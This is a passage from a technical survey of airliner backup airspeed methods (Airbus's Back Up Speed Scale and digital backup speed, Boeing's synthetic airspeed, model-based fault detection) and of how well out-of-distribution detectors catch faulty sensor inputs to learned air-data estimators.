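Because the speed estimate depends on the square root of weight, a small percentage error in weight causes about half that percentage error in speed. An error in angle of attack matters more in cruise, where one degree changes the lift coefficient by a large fraction. A reading one degree too high lowers the estimated calibrated airspeed from 272 to about 246 kt, close to the BEA's figure of 25 kt per degree. The method is least accurate in fast cruise and most accurate at low speed, where the lift coefficient is higher.

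The same equation also gives the angle of attack from a known speed, or the weight from speed and angle of attack. The "CHECK GW" message on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan came from this kind of weight estimate.

### The Back Up Speed Scale

Airbus's Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS) replaces the normal speed scale on both pilots' displays with coloured bands and a pointer. It gives no speed in knots. The pilots adjust pitch and thrust to keep the pointer in the green band, which lies above the stall speed and below the speeds that could damage the structure. The pointer's position depends on angle of attack, so a blocked pitot probe does not affect it. GPS altitude replaces pressure altitude.

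Airbus has offered the backup speed scale as an option on the A330 and A340 since 2006 and on the A320 family since 2007, and it is standard on the A380. The ATSB cites a reported price of about €300,000 per aircraft in 2010.

The scale appears only when the crew switches off all three air data references (ADRs). On older aircraft, that would also have removed the angle of attack and the stall warning. Aircraft with the scale therefore send angle of attack through the inertial part of each unit, as Airbus explains. This routing mattered on the flight from Brisbane, because the covered probes measured less than 60 kt and the ADRs therefore marked every angle of attack as invalid. The same rule had silenced the stall warning on Air France 447. At lift-off, the flight control computers rejected all three ADRs and changed to alternate law.

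The crew climbed by pitch and thrust and worked through the unreliable speed procedure. About 12 minutes after take-off, at roughly 11,000 ft, they switched off the ADRs and the scale appeared. They used it as their main speed reference for the remaining 50 minutes, cross-checked it against ground speeds from air traffic control, and landed safely. The ATSB thought the scale had probably made errors much less likely. The scale is not precise, though, and while the crew were using it on the descent, the aeroplane probably exceeded the speed limit for its flaps by up to 5 kt.

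Switching off the ADRs has other costs:

- The crew must not use the speed brakes, because they change the lift the wing produces at a given angle of attack.
- The crew must control cabin pressure by hand and lower the landing gear by gravity.
- Nosewheel steering does not work after landing.
- No procedure allows the crew to switch the ADRs back on in flight.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the older scale an upper limit of flight level 250, or about 25,000 ft. Above that, the crew should leave one ADR on and fly by pitch and thrust, according to *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, a forum post that appears to quote an Airbus manual. The limit may exist because a one-degree error produces a speed error five times as large in knots in cruise as on approach, and because ice crystals at high altitude usually clear within a minute or two, which makes an irreversible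 action a poor choice. Air France 447 lost its airspeeds at 35,000 ft, so even with the scale on board, this procedure would have had the crew fly by pitch and thrust first.

### Airbus's digital backup speed

The newer Airbus system uses weight and load factor as well as angle of attack to calculate a speed in knots, accurate to within 15 kt. The last digit has a line through it to remind pilots not to rely on that digit. Pilots can press a button to switch between this speed and the one from the pitot probes, which lets them return to the probes once the ice has melted.

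A separate estimate also helps a computer choose between sensors. Suppose two iced probes both give 97 kt, the third gives 272 kt and the backup speed is 265 kt. A majority vote would choose 97 kt, but the backup speed supports the third probe. The backup speed could not settle a disagreement between 272 and 262 kt, because both are within 15 kt of it.

The newer system also lets the autopilot and automatic thrust keep working with fewer than two good airspeed sources, as Airbus describes:

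| Air data still available | Autopilot and automatic thrust |
|---|---|
| One ADR | Stay on, but cannot land the aeroplane automatically |
| Digital backup speed only | Stay on, but follow only targets that the pilots select |
| None | With flaps and landing gear up, hold altitude and heading, with thrust set for a speed in the middle of the safe range |

The function in the last row is close to the intermediate step that the A330 lacked on Air France 447. Airbus developed these functions for the A350 and aims to bring the A320 family, A330 and A380 as close as possible to the same standard. The software is free for aircraft that can use it. Another change limits how far the nose can rise in alternate law when the flaps are up.

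### Boeing's synthetic airspeed

Boeing's patent *Alternative method to determine the air mass state of an aircraft* describes a system that uses the lift equation to check the angle-of-attack vanes and the pressure sensors against each other. The system calculates dynamic pressure, ½ρV², from the vane readings and compares it with the value from the pitot and static sensors. It also calculates an angle of attack from the pressures and compares it with the vane readings. If either comparison fails, the system can warn the crew and supply the calculated value to the flight controls.

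Weight is the weak input, because it starts with a figure that a dispatcher enters. The patent therefore includes a check during the take-off run, where Newton's second law gives an independent estimate:

weight (as a mass) = (thrust − drag) / acceleration

If the two weights differ by less than about 15%, the system keeps the entered one. Otherwise it assumes 90% of the maximum take-off weight. An error just inside the limit would still shift a 140 kt approach speed by about 10 kt. Boeing gives the normal accuracy of the synthetic airspeed as about ±5 kt in 95% of cases. GPS altitude is accurate enough for the calculation because an error of 1,000 ft changes the result by less than 1.3 kt at Mach 0.85 and about 30,000 ft.

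According to The Points Guy's *Why pilots need airspeed indications*, if all three pitot sources fail on a Boeing 787, the aircraft calculates a backup airspeed from its angle of attack and displays it to the pilots. But a backup helps only once a computer has recognised the fault. The FAA (2016) had three reports of 787s whose displayed airspeed suddenly dropped far below the actual speed, probably because water or ice had affected two or three pitot probes at once. Both pilots' displays normally show the same airspeed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. In one case the pilot overrode the autopilot in response to the false speed.

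The false speed could appear before the system detected it and warned the crew, according to the US Department of Transportation. The FAA addressed this with a flight manual change that told crews not to make abrupt control inputs after a sudden drop in airspeed and to disconnect the autopilot before flying by hand. Any monitor that waits to confirm a fault leaves a period when pilots can react to a false reading before the computer rejects it.

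### What each backup depends on

Pitch-and-thrust tables are older than any of these systems. In steady flight at a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular pitch attitude and engine speed produce a predictable airspeed. The pilots set pitch and thrust from a table and let the aeroplane settle at that airspeed. On Airbus aircraft without the backup scale, they leave one air data reference (ADR) on to keep the stall warning.

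| Method | What the pilots get | What must work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back Up Speed Scale | Coloured safe range | Vanes, inertial units; GPS for altitude | Frozen vanes; upper altitude limit |
| Airbus digital backup speed | Speed within 15 kt | Vanes, accelerometers, weight, flap position | Frozen vanes; wrong weight |
| Boeing's synthetic airspeed | Speed within about 5 kt | Vanes, accelerometers, weight, positions of flaps and control surfaces | Frozen vanes; wrong weight |
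| Pitch-and-thrust tables | Settings that produce a safe speed | Attitude display, engine indications, weight, altitude | Slow to settle; unreliable in strong turbulence |

The first three methods all depend on the vanes. If the vanes freeze at 2.5 degrees, the speed calculated from lift stays near 461 kt in level flight, however much the aeroplane slows down. A crew that had switched off the ADRs and was following a backup scale would see the pointer stay in the green as the wing approached a stall. The tables do not use the vanes, so they are a useful last resort, but they do not show the actual speed if the aeroplane has not settled as expected.

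### Residuals and thresholds

Engineers call the general method behind these checks model-based fault detection. A computer predicts what a sensor should read, subtracts the prediction from the reading and tests the difference, called the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value; report a fault if |r| > J for longer than T

The threshold J is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose that a synthetic airspeed has random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 kt, which corresponds to Boeing's ±5 kt, and that the computer makes an independent comparison every ten seconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the measured speed has no noise of its own, the results are:

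| Threshold | False alarms | Chance that one comparison detects a 15 kt fault |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 kt | About one per hour | 99.9% |
| 10 kt | About one in 44 hours | 97.7% |
| 15 kt | About one in 1.4 million hours | 50% |

A real system would do worse than this because its errors are not independent, since a wrong weight stays wrong for the whole flight. In the cruise example, a weight 10% too high adds about 15 kt to the estimated calibrated airspeed, so a threshold of 10 kt would produce a continuous false alarm. Waiting longer before reporting a fault would not prevent it.

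A large residual also does not identify what is wrong. The lift equation links speed, angle of attack and weight, and an error in any of them produces a mismatch. A further estimate can narrow it down. In wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack equals the pitch attitude minus the angle of climb, both of which inertial sensors can supply. This was the calculation that contradicted the left vane on Lion Air 610. With the same illustrative aeroplane:

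| Fault | Measured speed | Speed from lift | Vane | Inertial angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitot probes blocked | 182 kt | 461 kt | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| Vanes 5 degrees too high | 461 kt | 328 kt | 7.5° | 2.5° |
| Weight 20% too low | 461 kt | 412 kt | 2.5° | 2.5° |

The inertial angle distinguishes a vane fault from a pitot fault or a wrong weight. A wrong weight looks like a pitot fault, but it is present from take-off rather than appearing suddenly. Another patent, *Flight control system for determining estimated dynamic pressure*, adds drag and engine thrust to the model so that the computer can also predict the aeroplane's forward acceleration. This gives the computer a second equation to test, but requires a good estimate of thrust.

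### Faults that the model absorbs

Many designs keep correcting their own prediction. A Kalman filter, the most common method, predicts the next speed from the last estimate and the measured acceleration, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the sensor reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × r

Here K is between 0 and 1. A sudden fault produces a large residual, but a slow drift may not, because the filter can follow it. If the sensor drifts by d per step, the residual settles at d/K. With K = 0.1 and one step per second, a drift of 2 kt per second produces a residual of 20 kt, which exceeds a 10 kt threshold. A drift of 0.2 kt per second produces a residual of only 2 kt, so the test doesn't detect it. After five minutes, the sensor is wrong by 60 kt and the estimate by 58 kt.

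Boeing's patent addresses a similar problem in a system that slowly adjusts its weight estimate during flight, over about 1,000 seconds, so that the calculated angle of attack matches the long-term inertial angle. A false airspeed could gradually distort the weight estimate until the two angles agreed, which would hide the error. To prevent this, the design limits how fast the estimate can change to about 20% above the fastest rate at which the aeroplane could physically lose weight by burning and dumping fuel.

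Airbus has worked on such estimators with ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory. *Model-Based Techniques for Virtual Sensing of Longitudinal Flight Parameters* (Hardier, Seren and Ezerzere, 2015) describes combining sensor data with a simulation of the aeroplane's motion to calculate important flight parameters in real time. The paper presents this as an alternative to adding sensors, which increases weight and maintenance. *An adaptive Extended Kalman Filter* (Alcalay, Seren and colleagues, 2018) addresses estimation when some sensors are faulty. An adaptive filter can reduce K for a suspect sensor, which keeps more of its error out of the estimate. Airbus and ONERA also hold a patent on monitoring and estimating flight parameters, *Method and Device for Monitoring and Estimating Parameters* (Goupil, Delporte and colleagues, 2022). *Hybrid Air Data System Architecture* (2024) describes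 flight tests of a system with synthetic estimates, conducted partly to give the certification authority evidence of compliance.

All these methods depend on a model that fits the current flight conditions. Boeing's model treats lift as a straight-line function of angle of attack, but a real wing's lift stops rising near the stall. The patented monitor therefore switches off near the stall angle and on the ground, and switches off or becomes less sensitive when the speed brakes are out. On Air France 447, the angle of attack passed 40 degrees. At 40 degrees, the straight line from the earlier example gives a CL of 4.26, several times what a wing with its flaps retracted can produce, so the calculated speed would be far too low. Even if every sensor was correct, the residual would be large because the model no longer applied.

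## Corrupted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs told apart

Airbus and Boeing calculate backup speeds from equations that engineers wrote. Researchers have also built estimators by fitting a function to recorded flights, which can capture effects that a simple equation leaves out. Such a function has no stated rule for conditions outside the recordings, so engineers often propose a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. The detector protects against a faulty sensor only if the faulty reading looks unfamiliar, and the frozen vanes on the two Airbus aircraft gave false but ordinary angles.

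### Training data and design domain

A learned model is a function f(x; θ), where x stands for the inputs and θ for a set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. For an air-data estimator, training typically looks for the θ that gives the smallest average squared error over N recorded examples:

(1/N) Σ ( f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ )²

Here xᵢ is a set of sensor readings and yᵢ is the correct answer. The formula includes only the N examples, so it does not directly constrain the output for inputs unlike them.

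The training distribution describes how often each combination of inputs occurs in the process that produced the training examples. In airline flights, an angle of attack of 2.5 degrees at Mach 0.8 is common and 40 degrees hardly ever occurs. Loosely, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training examples. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines it as data sampled from a different distribution than the training data, for example at a different time or in a different environment.

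The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which engineers intend the model to work. It gives a range for each operating parameter, and one range may depend on another. For example, the permitted angle of attack might depend on Mach number. EASA's definitions are still guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first proposal for AI rules in aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

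The design domain and the training data need not match. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aeroplane. Their design domain required, among other things, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a bank of no more than 10 degrees. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset met the limits on position and attitude, and the researchers discarded the rest. They later added blur and noise to test images but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so a check on those limits could not detect the damage.

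Engineers also have to show that they have tested the whole domain. Stefani (2026) points out that a design domain is often just a list of conditions, which doesn't provide a practical way to prove that the tests cover it.

### Air data from a network

Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, trained a network to estimate angle of attack and sideslip without vanes. The inputs were the flight variables that correlated most strongly with those angles. The network has two hidden layers and is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier readings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, keeps it from fitting the examples too closely. The data came from test flights, and simulations filled the gaps.

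*AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft* describes a network that reconstructs airspeed when a pitot tube is partly blocked, with a typical (root-mean-square) error below 6 ft per second, or about 3.6 kt. This is smaller than the 15 kt accuracy of Airbus's digital backup speed, but such figures depend on the test data. Brandl, in a dissertation on a neural virtual sensor, reports higher uncertainty with flight data than with simulated data. Tarascio, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Artificial Neural Networks' performance*, add that such data-driven estimators remain specific to one aircraft.

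The running example is a hypothetical recurrent network like that of Sahu and colleagues, except that it estimates true airspeed from angle of attack, load factor, weight and air density. It is a learned version of the calculation of speed from lift. Its training flights contain angles of attack from 0 to 8 degrees, and within this range its estimates match the airspeed of the illustrative 200-tonne airliner at 35,000 ft to within a few knots.

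| Case | Angle received | True angle | Familiar? | Correct? | Estimated speed | True speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | 2.5° | 2.5° | Yes | Yes | 461 kt | 461 kt |
| Vanes frozen near 4°, aeroplane slowing | 4° | 7° | Yes | No | 405 kt | 336 kt |
| Deep stall | 40° | 40° | No | Yes | Not fixed by the training data | Far below cruise speed |
| Data spike in cruise | 50.6° | 2.3° | No | No | Not fixed by the training data | About 468 kt |

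The training data determines whether an input is familiar, but not whether it matches the actual state of the aeroplane. Adding simulated stalls to the training set would make 40 degrees familiar without changing the flight. Repairing the frozen vanes would correct their readings, even with the same training set.

A detector that rejects every unfamiliar input would accept the familiar-looking readings from the frozen vanes and reject the true angle of attack in the stall. The 60-knot rule on Air France 447 had a similar flaw because it discarded angles of attack that were extreme but real.

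### When the inputs are right and the answer is wrong

A network can return a wrong output even when its inputs are correct and familiar. Suppose ice on the wing reduces lift by 10% at any given angle. To stay level at 2.5 degrees, the aeroplane must fly at about 486 kt, but the network still returns 461 kt because none of its inputs measures the ice. EASA uses "novelty" for data that lies inside the stated design domain but would fall outside it if engineers had included a parameter they missed.

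*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses image classifiers to show that an input's similarity to the training data does not determine whether a model gets it right. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. It classified 94% of unaltered test images correctly, 80% when the researchers doubled their brightness, and 38% at four times the brightness. The researchers argue that no objective point on this scale marks where an image becomes out-of-distribution, and that a monitor should instead aim to reject the inputs the model gets wrong.

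This is a better target for a monitor, but it doesn't remove the problem of false data. In the frozen-vane case, the network may have learned the relationship between angle and speed perfectly, but it gives the right answer for 4 degrees when the aeroplane is actually at a different angle.

### The argument for a detector

The case for relying on an OOD detector has three premises:

1. Corrupted inputs are unfamiliar.
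2. The detector flags unfamiliar inputs.
3. The aeroplane then handles flagged inputs safely.

If all three claims hold, corrupted inputs do no harm. Whether detectors flag unfamiliar inputs is disputed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors measure a model's uncertainty or the distance between internal features, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity. Whether a flagged input is handled safely depends on the rest of the aeroplane. But the argument has an earlier problem with its claim that corrupted inputs are unfamiliar.

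That claim fits Qantas 72 and Ethiopian 302 well, because the 50.6-degree spike on the first and the 74.5-degree reading on the second lie far outside normal flight. It fits Lion Air 610 less well, because a reading of 18 degrees is rare but possible. It fails for individual readings on XL Airways 888T and the A321 near Pamplona, because the vanes froze at angles they had measured correctly moments before.

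Under EASA's definition, readings from frozen vanes are out-of-distribution if no vane was frozen in the training flights, because they come from a different process. But a detector receives only the reading, not the process behind it. A frozen 4.0 and a true 4.0 are the same number, so any detector that looks at that number alone must treat them alike. Even under this definition, then, the argument uses "unfamiliar" in two senses, one for the origin of a frozen reading and the other for the kind of value a detector can flag.

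Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, using the known labels of their test images to reject every out-of-distribution image and accept all the others. Even when the out-of-distribution images showed kinds of object that the network had never trained on, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network made those errors on in-distribution images. The experiment used image classifiers, so the percentage doesn't measure how such a detector would perform on air data.

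### Looking at more than one reading

A sensor reading can look normal alone but wrong as part of a series. Suppose a healthy vane's recorded angle repeats exactly from one second to the next one time in five. If the repeats were independent, ten in a row would happen by chance about once in 10 million (5¹⁰) attempts, while a frozen vane would produce them every time. In smooth air, successive readings are not independent and long runs of equal values are much more common, so a detector would need examples from calm flights to avoid false alarms.

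Comparing several sensors can also reveal a false value. For example, an angle of attack of 4 degrees, a speed of 461 kt and a load factor of 1 are each common in cruise, but for the illustrative airliner they cannot all be true at once. At that speed, an angle of 4 degrees would produce about 1.3 times the lift needed for level flight, so the accelerometers should read about 1.3. The same angle would be correct in a pull-up with that load factor.

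The running example cannot make this comparison when the pitot probes have failed, because it then has no measured speed. It would need pitch attitude and climb angle as additional inputs to compare the vane's reading with the inertial angle. *Augmented Imagefication* similarly gives its network inertial measurements along with the air data, because the forces on an aeroplane depend on its design but the accelerations they produce can be measured directly.

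The Neural Double Observer Scheme from ANITI (2026), an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, has two learned models for each pitot tube, vane and static port. One estimates the sensor's reading from the relationship between sensors, and the other predicts how the readings should change over time. The scheme then applies the usual residual test, but its predictions are learned from training data instead of calculated from written equations.

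These methods make it much more plausible that corrupted inputs are unfamiliar, though not in every case. A vane that freezes in steady cruise agrees with the other sensors until the speed, weight or load factor changes. A fault that affects several inputs consistently can also go undetected. If an ADIRU sent slightly wrong values for both pitch attitude and angle of attack, for example, the two might still agree.

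### When the training data contain the fault

Whether a corrupted input is familiar to a model also depends on whether the training data included faults. *AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft* includes a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data. Training on faults can make an estimator more accurate when the same faults occur in flight, but an OOD detector fitted to the same examples would be less likely to flag them.

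Faults can enter a training set by accident too. The Transavia 737 flew for nearly three years with a sticking vane before the first alerts. If an engineer unaware of the fault had trained an estimator on that aeroplane's recordings, the estimator would have treated the vane's stepwise movement as normal. EASA uses the term "inlier" for a wrong value that falls inside the design domain because of a data-management error. Its example is a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and it warns that such values are hard to tell from good ones.

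### Outside the data

A written control law specifies a response to every input, even if the response is bad. In the illustrative lift equation, an input of 50.6 degrees gives a false speed of about 143 kt. An engineer can foresee this error and switch the formula off near the stall, as in Boeing's patent.

A learned model also produces an output for any set of numbers. A computer can calculate that output in advance, but nobody chose it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Such a network is made of straight-line pieces, and beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line. In the running example, the speed falls by about 17.6 kt per degree between 6 and 8 degrees. If a ReLU network extended that line to 50.6 degrees, it would return −430 kt.

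A negative speed is easy to reject, but a network whose units level off at large inputs could return about 300 kt, which is wrong but plausible. The model's confidence may not reveal the error. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, cites theory and experiments in which classifiers assigned a high probability to one of their known classes when the input resembled none of them.

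Learned models can also depend on cues that their designers did not choose. *Machine Learning–Aided Synthetic Air Data System for Commercial Aircraft* (2024), which used an airline's flight recordings to estimate air data, reports that angle of attack and airspeed correlated more strongly with stabiliser position than with any other variable. This makes sense in normal flight, because a slower aeroplane usually needs more nose-up trim.

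On Lion Air 610, a faulty vane gave a false angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabiliser in response. A model that relied on stabiliser position would have treated this movement as evidence of a change in speed. The strong correlation between stabiliser position and speed does not prove that the fitted models relied on this cue, but using it could have reduced their training error.

*Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (2026) describes a network that estimates speed and angle of attack from vibrations inside a cone-shaped vehicle in a wind tunnel. The sensors never touch the outside air, so ice could not block them as it blocks a pitot tube. But if each tunnel run had its own background vibration, the network could learn to recognise the run from that vibration instead of detecting the airflow, and the background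 vibration would be a useless cue in flight.

### Written rules also met unforeseen inputs

Defenders of learned models can point out that written rules caused the accidents. The A330's angle-of-attack algorithm and the 60-knot rule were both explicit, but someone can write an explicit rule without considering every input it will receive.

This reply is right about foresight, but written rules are still easier to repair. The ATSB could trace the Qantas pitch-down to one step in the algorithm, and Airbus could redesign that part. With a network, engineers can add the failed case to the training data, but retraining adjusts many numbers at once and may change the output in conditions the network handled correctly before, so they have to test those conditions again.

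Engineers can narrow the difference by building physics into the training. *Hybrid Kalman filter and physics-informed long short-term memory* (2026) describes a recurrent network that replaces the vanes when two angle-of-attack sensors fail. The training penalises both errors against recorded data and estimates that conflict with physics. In tests on flight data with artificial faults, the estimates were best when the physics penalty made up 15% of the total penalty. Physical laws also apply outside the recorded conditions, so the physics penalty gives the network some guidance there, but it does not guarantee that the estimates will follow those laws for inputs absent from the training data.

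## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how well they do

An OOD detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can add most detectors to a trained network without retraining it. The main types measure the network's confidence, the input's distance from the training examples, the error in reconstructing the input, or the input's estimated probability.

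### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier chooses between classes, such as types of vehicle in a photo. It computes a number z for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(class c) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities. The energy score, one of the alternatives that Li and colleagues list, uses the logits directly, and a low energy counts as familiar:

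E = −ln Σ e^(z_k)

If one image produces the logits 10, 8 and 2, and another produces 4, 2 and −4, the largest probability is 88% for both because the differences between the logits are the same. The energies are −10.1 and −4.1, so only the energy score shows that the network responded less strongly to the second image.

Both scores are open to Li and colleagues' objection that a model's uncertainty about an input is not the same as the input being unfamiliar. A network trained on cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, and it may have low confidence in a blurred image of a familiar vehicle. Neither score suits the hypothetical airspeed network of the running example, because that network outputs a speed rather than choosing among classes.

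### Distance from the training examples

Distance-based detectors usually work on features, the values in one of the network's hidden layers. The best-known score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the list of features for input x, μ is their average over the training examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a classifier, the detector computes a separate average for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

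The formula also works directly on sensor readings. Suppose that in an airliner's cruise data the angle of attack averages 2.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.4, and calibrated airspeed averages 272 kt with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation ρ between them is −0.9, because a slower aeroplane needs a larger angle. If a and b are the two deviations from average, in standard deviations, the formula becomes:

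D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the data follow a normal distribution, 95% of healthy readings have a D² below 5.99, which can serve as the threshold.

| Situation | Angle received | Airspeed | D² | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensors, slower flight | 3.3° | 252 kt | 4.2 | No |
| Vane about 1.5 degrees too high | 3.3° | 292 kt | 80 | Yes |
| Vane frozen, speed unchanged | 2.5° | 272 kt | 0 | No |
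| Vane frozen, aeroplane 10 kt slower | 2.5° | 262 kt | 5.3 | No |
| Vane frozen, aeroplane 20 kt slower | 2.5° | 252 kt | 21 | Yes |

The first two rows have the same angle, and both speeds are 20 kt from the average. Only the second row combines speed and angle wrongly, and its distance is larger because the covariance matrix roughly captures the relationship between them in the lift equation. A vane that has just frozen gets the best possible score, and the detector flags it only once the aeroplane has slowed by about 11 kt.

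A simpler method, the "bounding box", is a range check on features inside a network. It records the lowest and highest value of each feature in training and flags anything outside those limits. A single box around the cruise data would pass the pair 3.3 degrees and 292 kt, because each value separately occurs in normal flight. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, divide the training examples into clusters and fit a tighter box to each. They score an input by how far it breaks the limits of the best-fitting box, for example by counting the features outside it. Nearest-neighbour detectors keep the training features and measure an input's distance to the closest ones. They can follow a distribution of any shape, but the computer has to store and search the examples.

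All these methods fail if the network has not learned features that distinguish the new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis score ranked a cat, aeroplane or truck as more familiar than a dog only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

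### Reconstruction error and density models

An autoencoder compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(x)‖², where g(x) is the rebuilt input. An autoencoder trained on the cruise data above could reduce each pair of readings to one number, the position along the line that links speed and angle. It would rebuild a healthy pair well and a mismatched pair badly. However, it would also rebuild a frozen vane's reading well until the speed changed. A very flexible autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar inputs accurately.

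A density model estimates how probable each input is. Training raises the density the model assigns to its training examples, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that this also brings the model's estimate closer to the distribution that produced them. A low density can therefore suggest that an input is unfamiliar, but this test can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, assigned higher densities to photos of house numbers than to images like those in their training set.

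A calculation shows how this can happen. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each one varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model has learned this perfectly. Apart from a constant, its log density is:

ln p(x) = −½ Σ xᵢ²

The log density of a typical training image is about −1,536. Unfamiliar images whose values vary only half as much have a sum of squares a quarter as large, so their log density is about −384, far higher than that of the training images. Each value in such an image is ordinary, but it is unusual for all of them to be this close to average at once.

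Real images are more complicated, but *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found the same tendency, with the highest densities for simple images and the lowest for complex ones. A density model can also compress data, and *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) interprets the result in terms of compression. An image with little detail takes few bits to store even if the model has never seen anything like it.

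The same problem can arise with a frozen vane, which produces the simplest possible signal. Suppose a healthy vane's successive changes follow a normal distribution around zero. The most probable change is then zero. After 100 identical readings, the log density of the frozen series is about 50 higher than that of a typical healthy one, so a detector that rejects only low densities would rate the frozen vane as more normal than the healthy one.

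*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether an input's density is close to the values usual for training data, which rules out densities that are too high as well as too low. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. In the vane example, it would do the same job as a frozen-value check.

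### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

A detector usually learns only from familiar inputs, which contain no information about which other inputs will arrive, and better scores cannot remove this limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in several settings no algorithm can be relied on to get close to the best possible detector, however many examples it gets. They add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

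Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input, as a healthy and a frozen vane can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when the two never produce the same input. It also finds cases in which learning becomes possible under a weaker standard, "non-uniform" learnability. Roughly, this means that enough examples will eventually produce a good detector, but nobody can say in advance how many will be enough for every distribution it might encounter. This guarantee is awkward for a safety case because an engineer would not know when to stop collecting flight data.

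No adjustment to a detector's score improves it for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, as Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose the original score ranks input x as more familiar than input y, and the adjusted score reverses or ties them. If the familiar source produces only x and the unfamiliar source only y, the original score separates them perfectly and the adjusted score does not. A designer therefore has to decide which unfamiliar inputs matter. For air data, that means listing faults such as freezing, drift and spikes, much as in a conventional failure analysis.

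### Benchmark results for near and far shifts

Researchers mostly test detectors on images and report two measures. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. The "false positive" in the name is a missed detection, whereas an avionics engineer would use the term for a false alarm.

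Results depend heavily on how different the unfamiliar images are. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text:

| Familiar images | Near shift | Accepted (FPR95) | AUROC | Far shift | Accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes | 60.9% | 0.842 | Textures | 18.2% | 0.967 |
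| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 0.842 | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.01% | 0.9997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | 0.918 | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.00% | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.84 may sound respectable, but here it goes with missing three unfamiliar images out of five.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 ImageNet images that carried one of the dataset's 1,000 labels but showed something else, such as a small fish labelled as an electric ray. The best combination of a detector and a network trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels still accepted 64.4% of these images. For the weakest network, even the best detector accepted 80.2%. Every combination in the study accepted at least 51%, including those with models that match images with text. These rates are close to a worst case, because human labellers had already confused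 the images with the familiar classes.

The choice of network also matters. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, their test is 3.8 times as hard as NINCO for the best network in that comparison, which implies that the network accepted only about 17 to 21% of NINCO's images, against 60.9% for the CLIP-based detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The kind of shift explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%. No detector was best in every case. Training methods that made the network more accurate than the standard version tended to make detection slightly worse.

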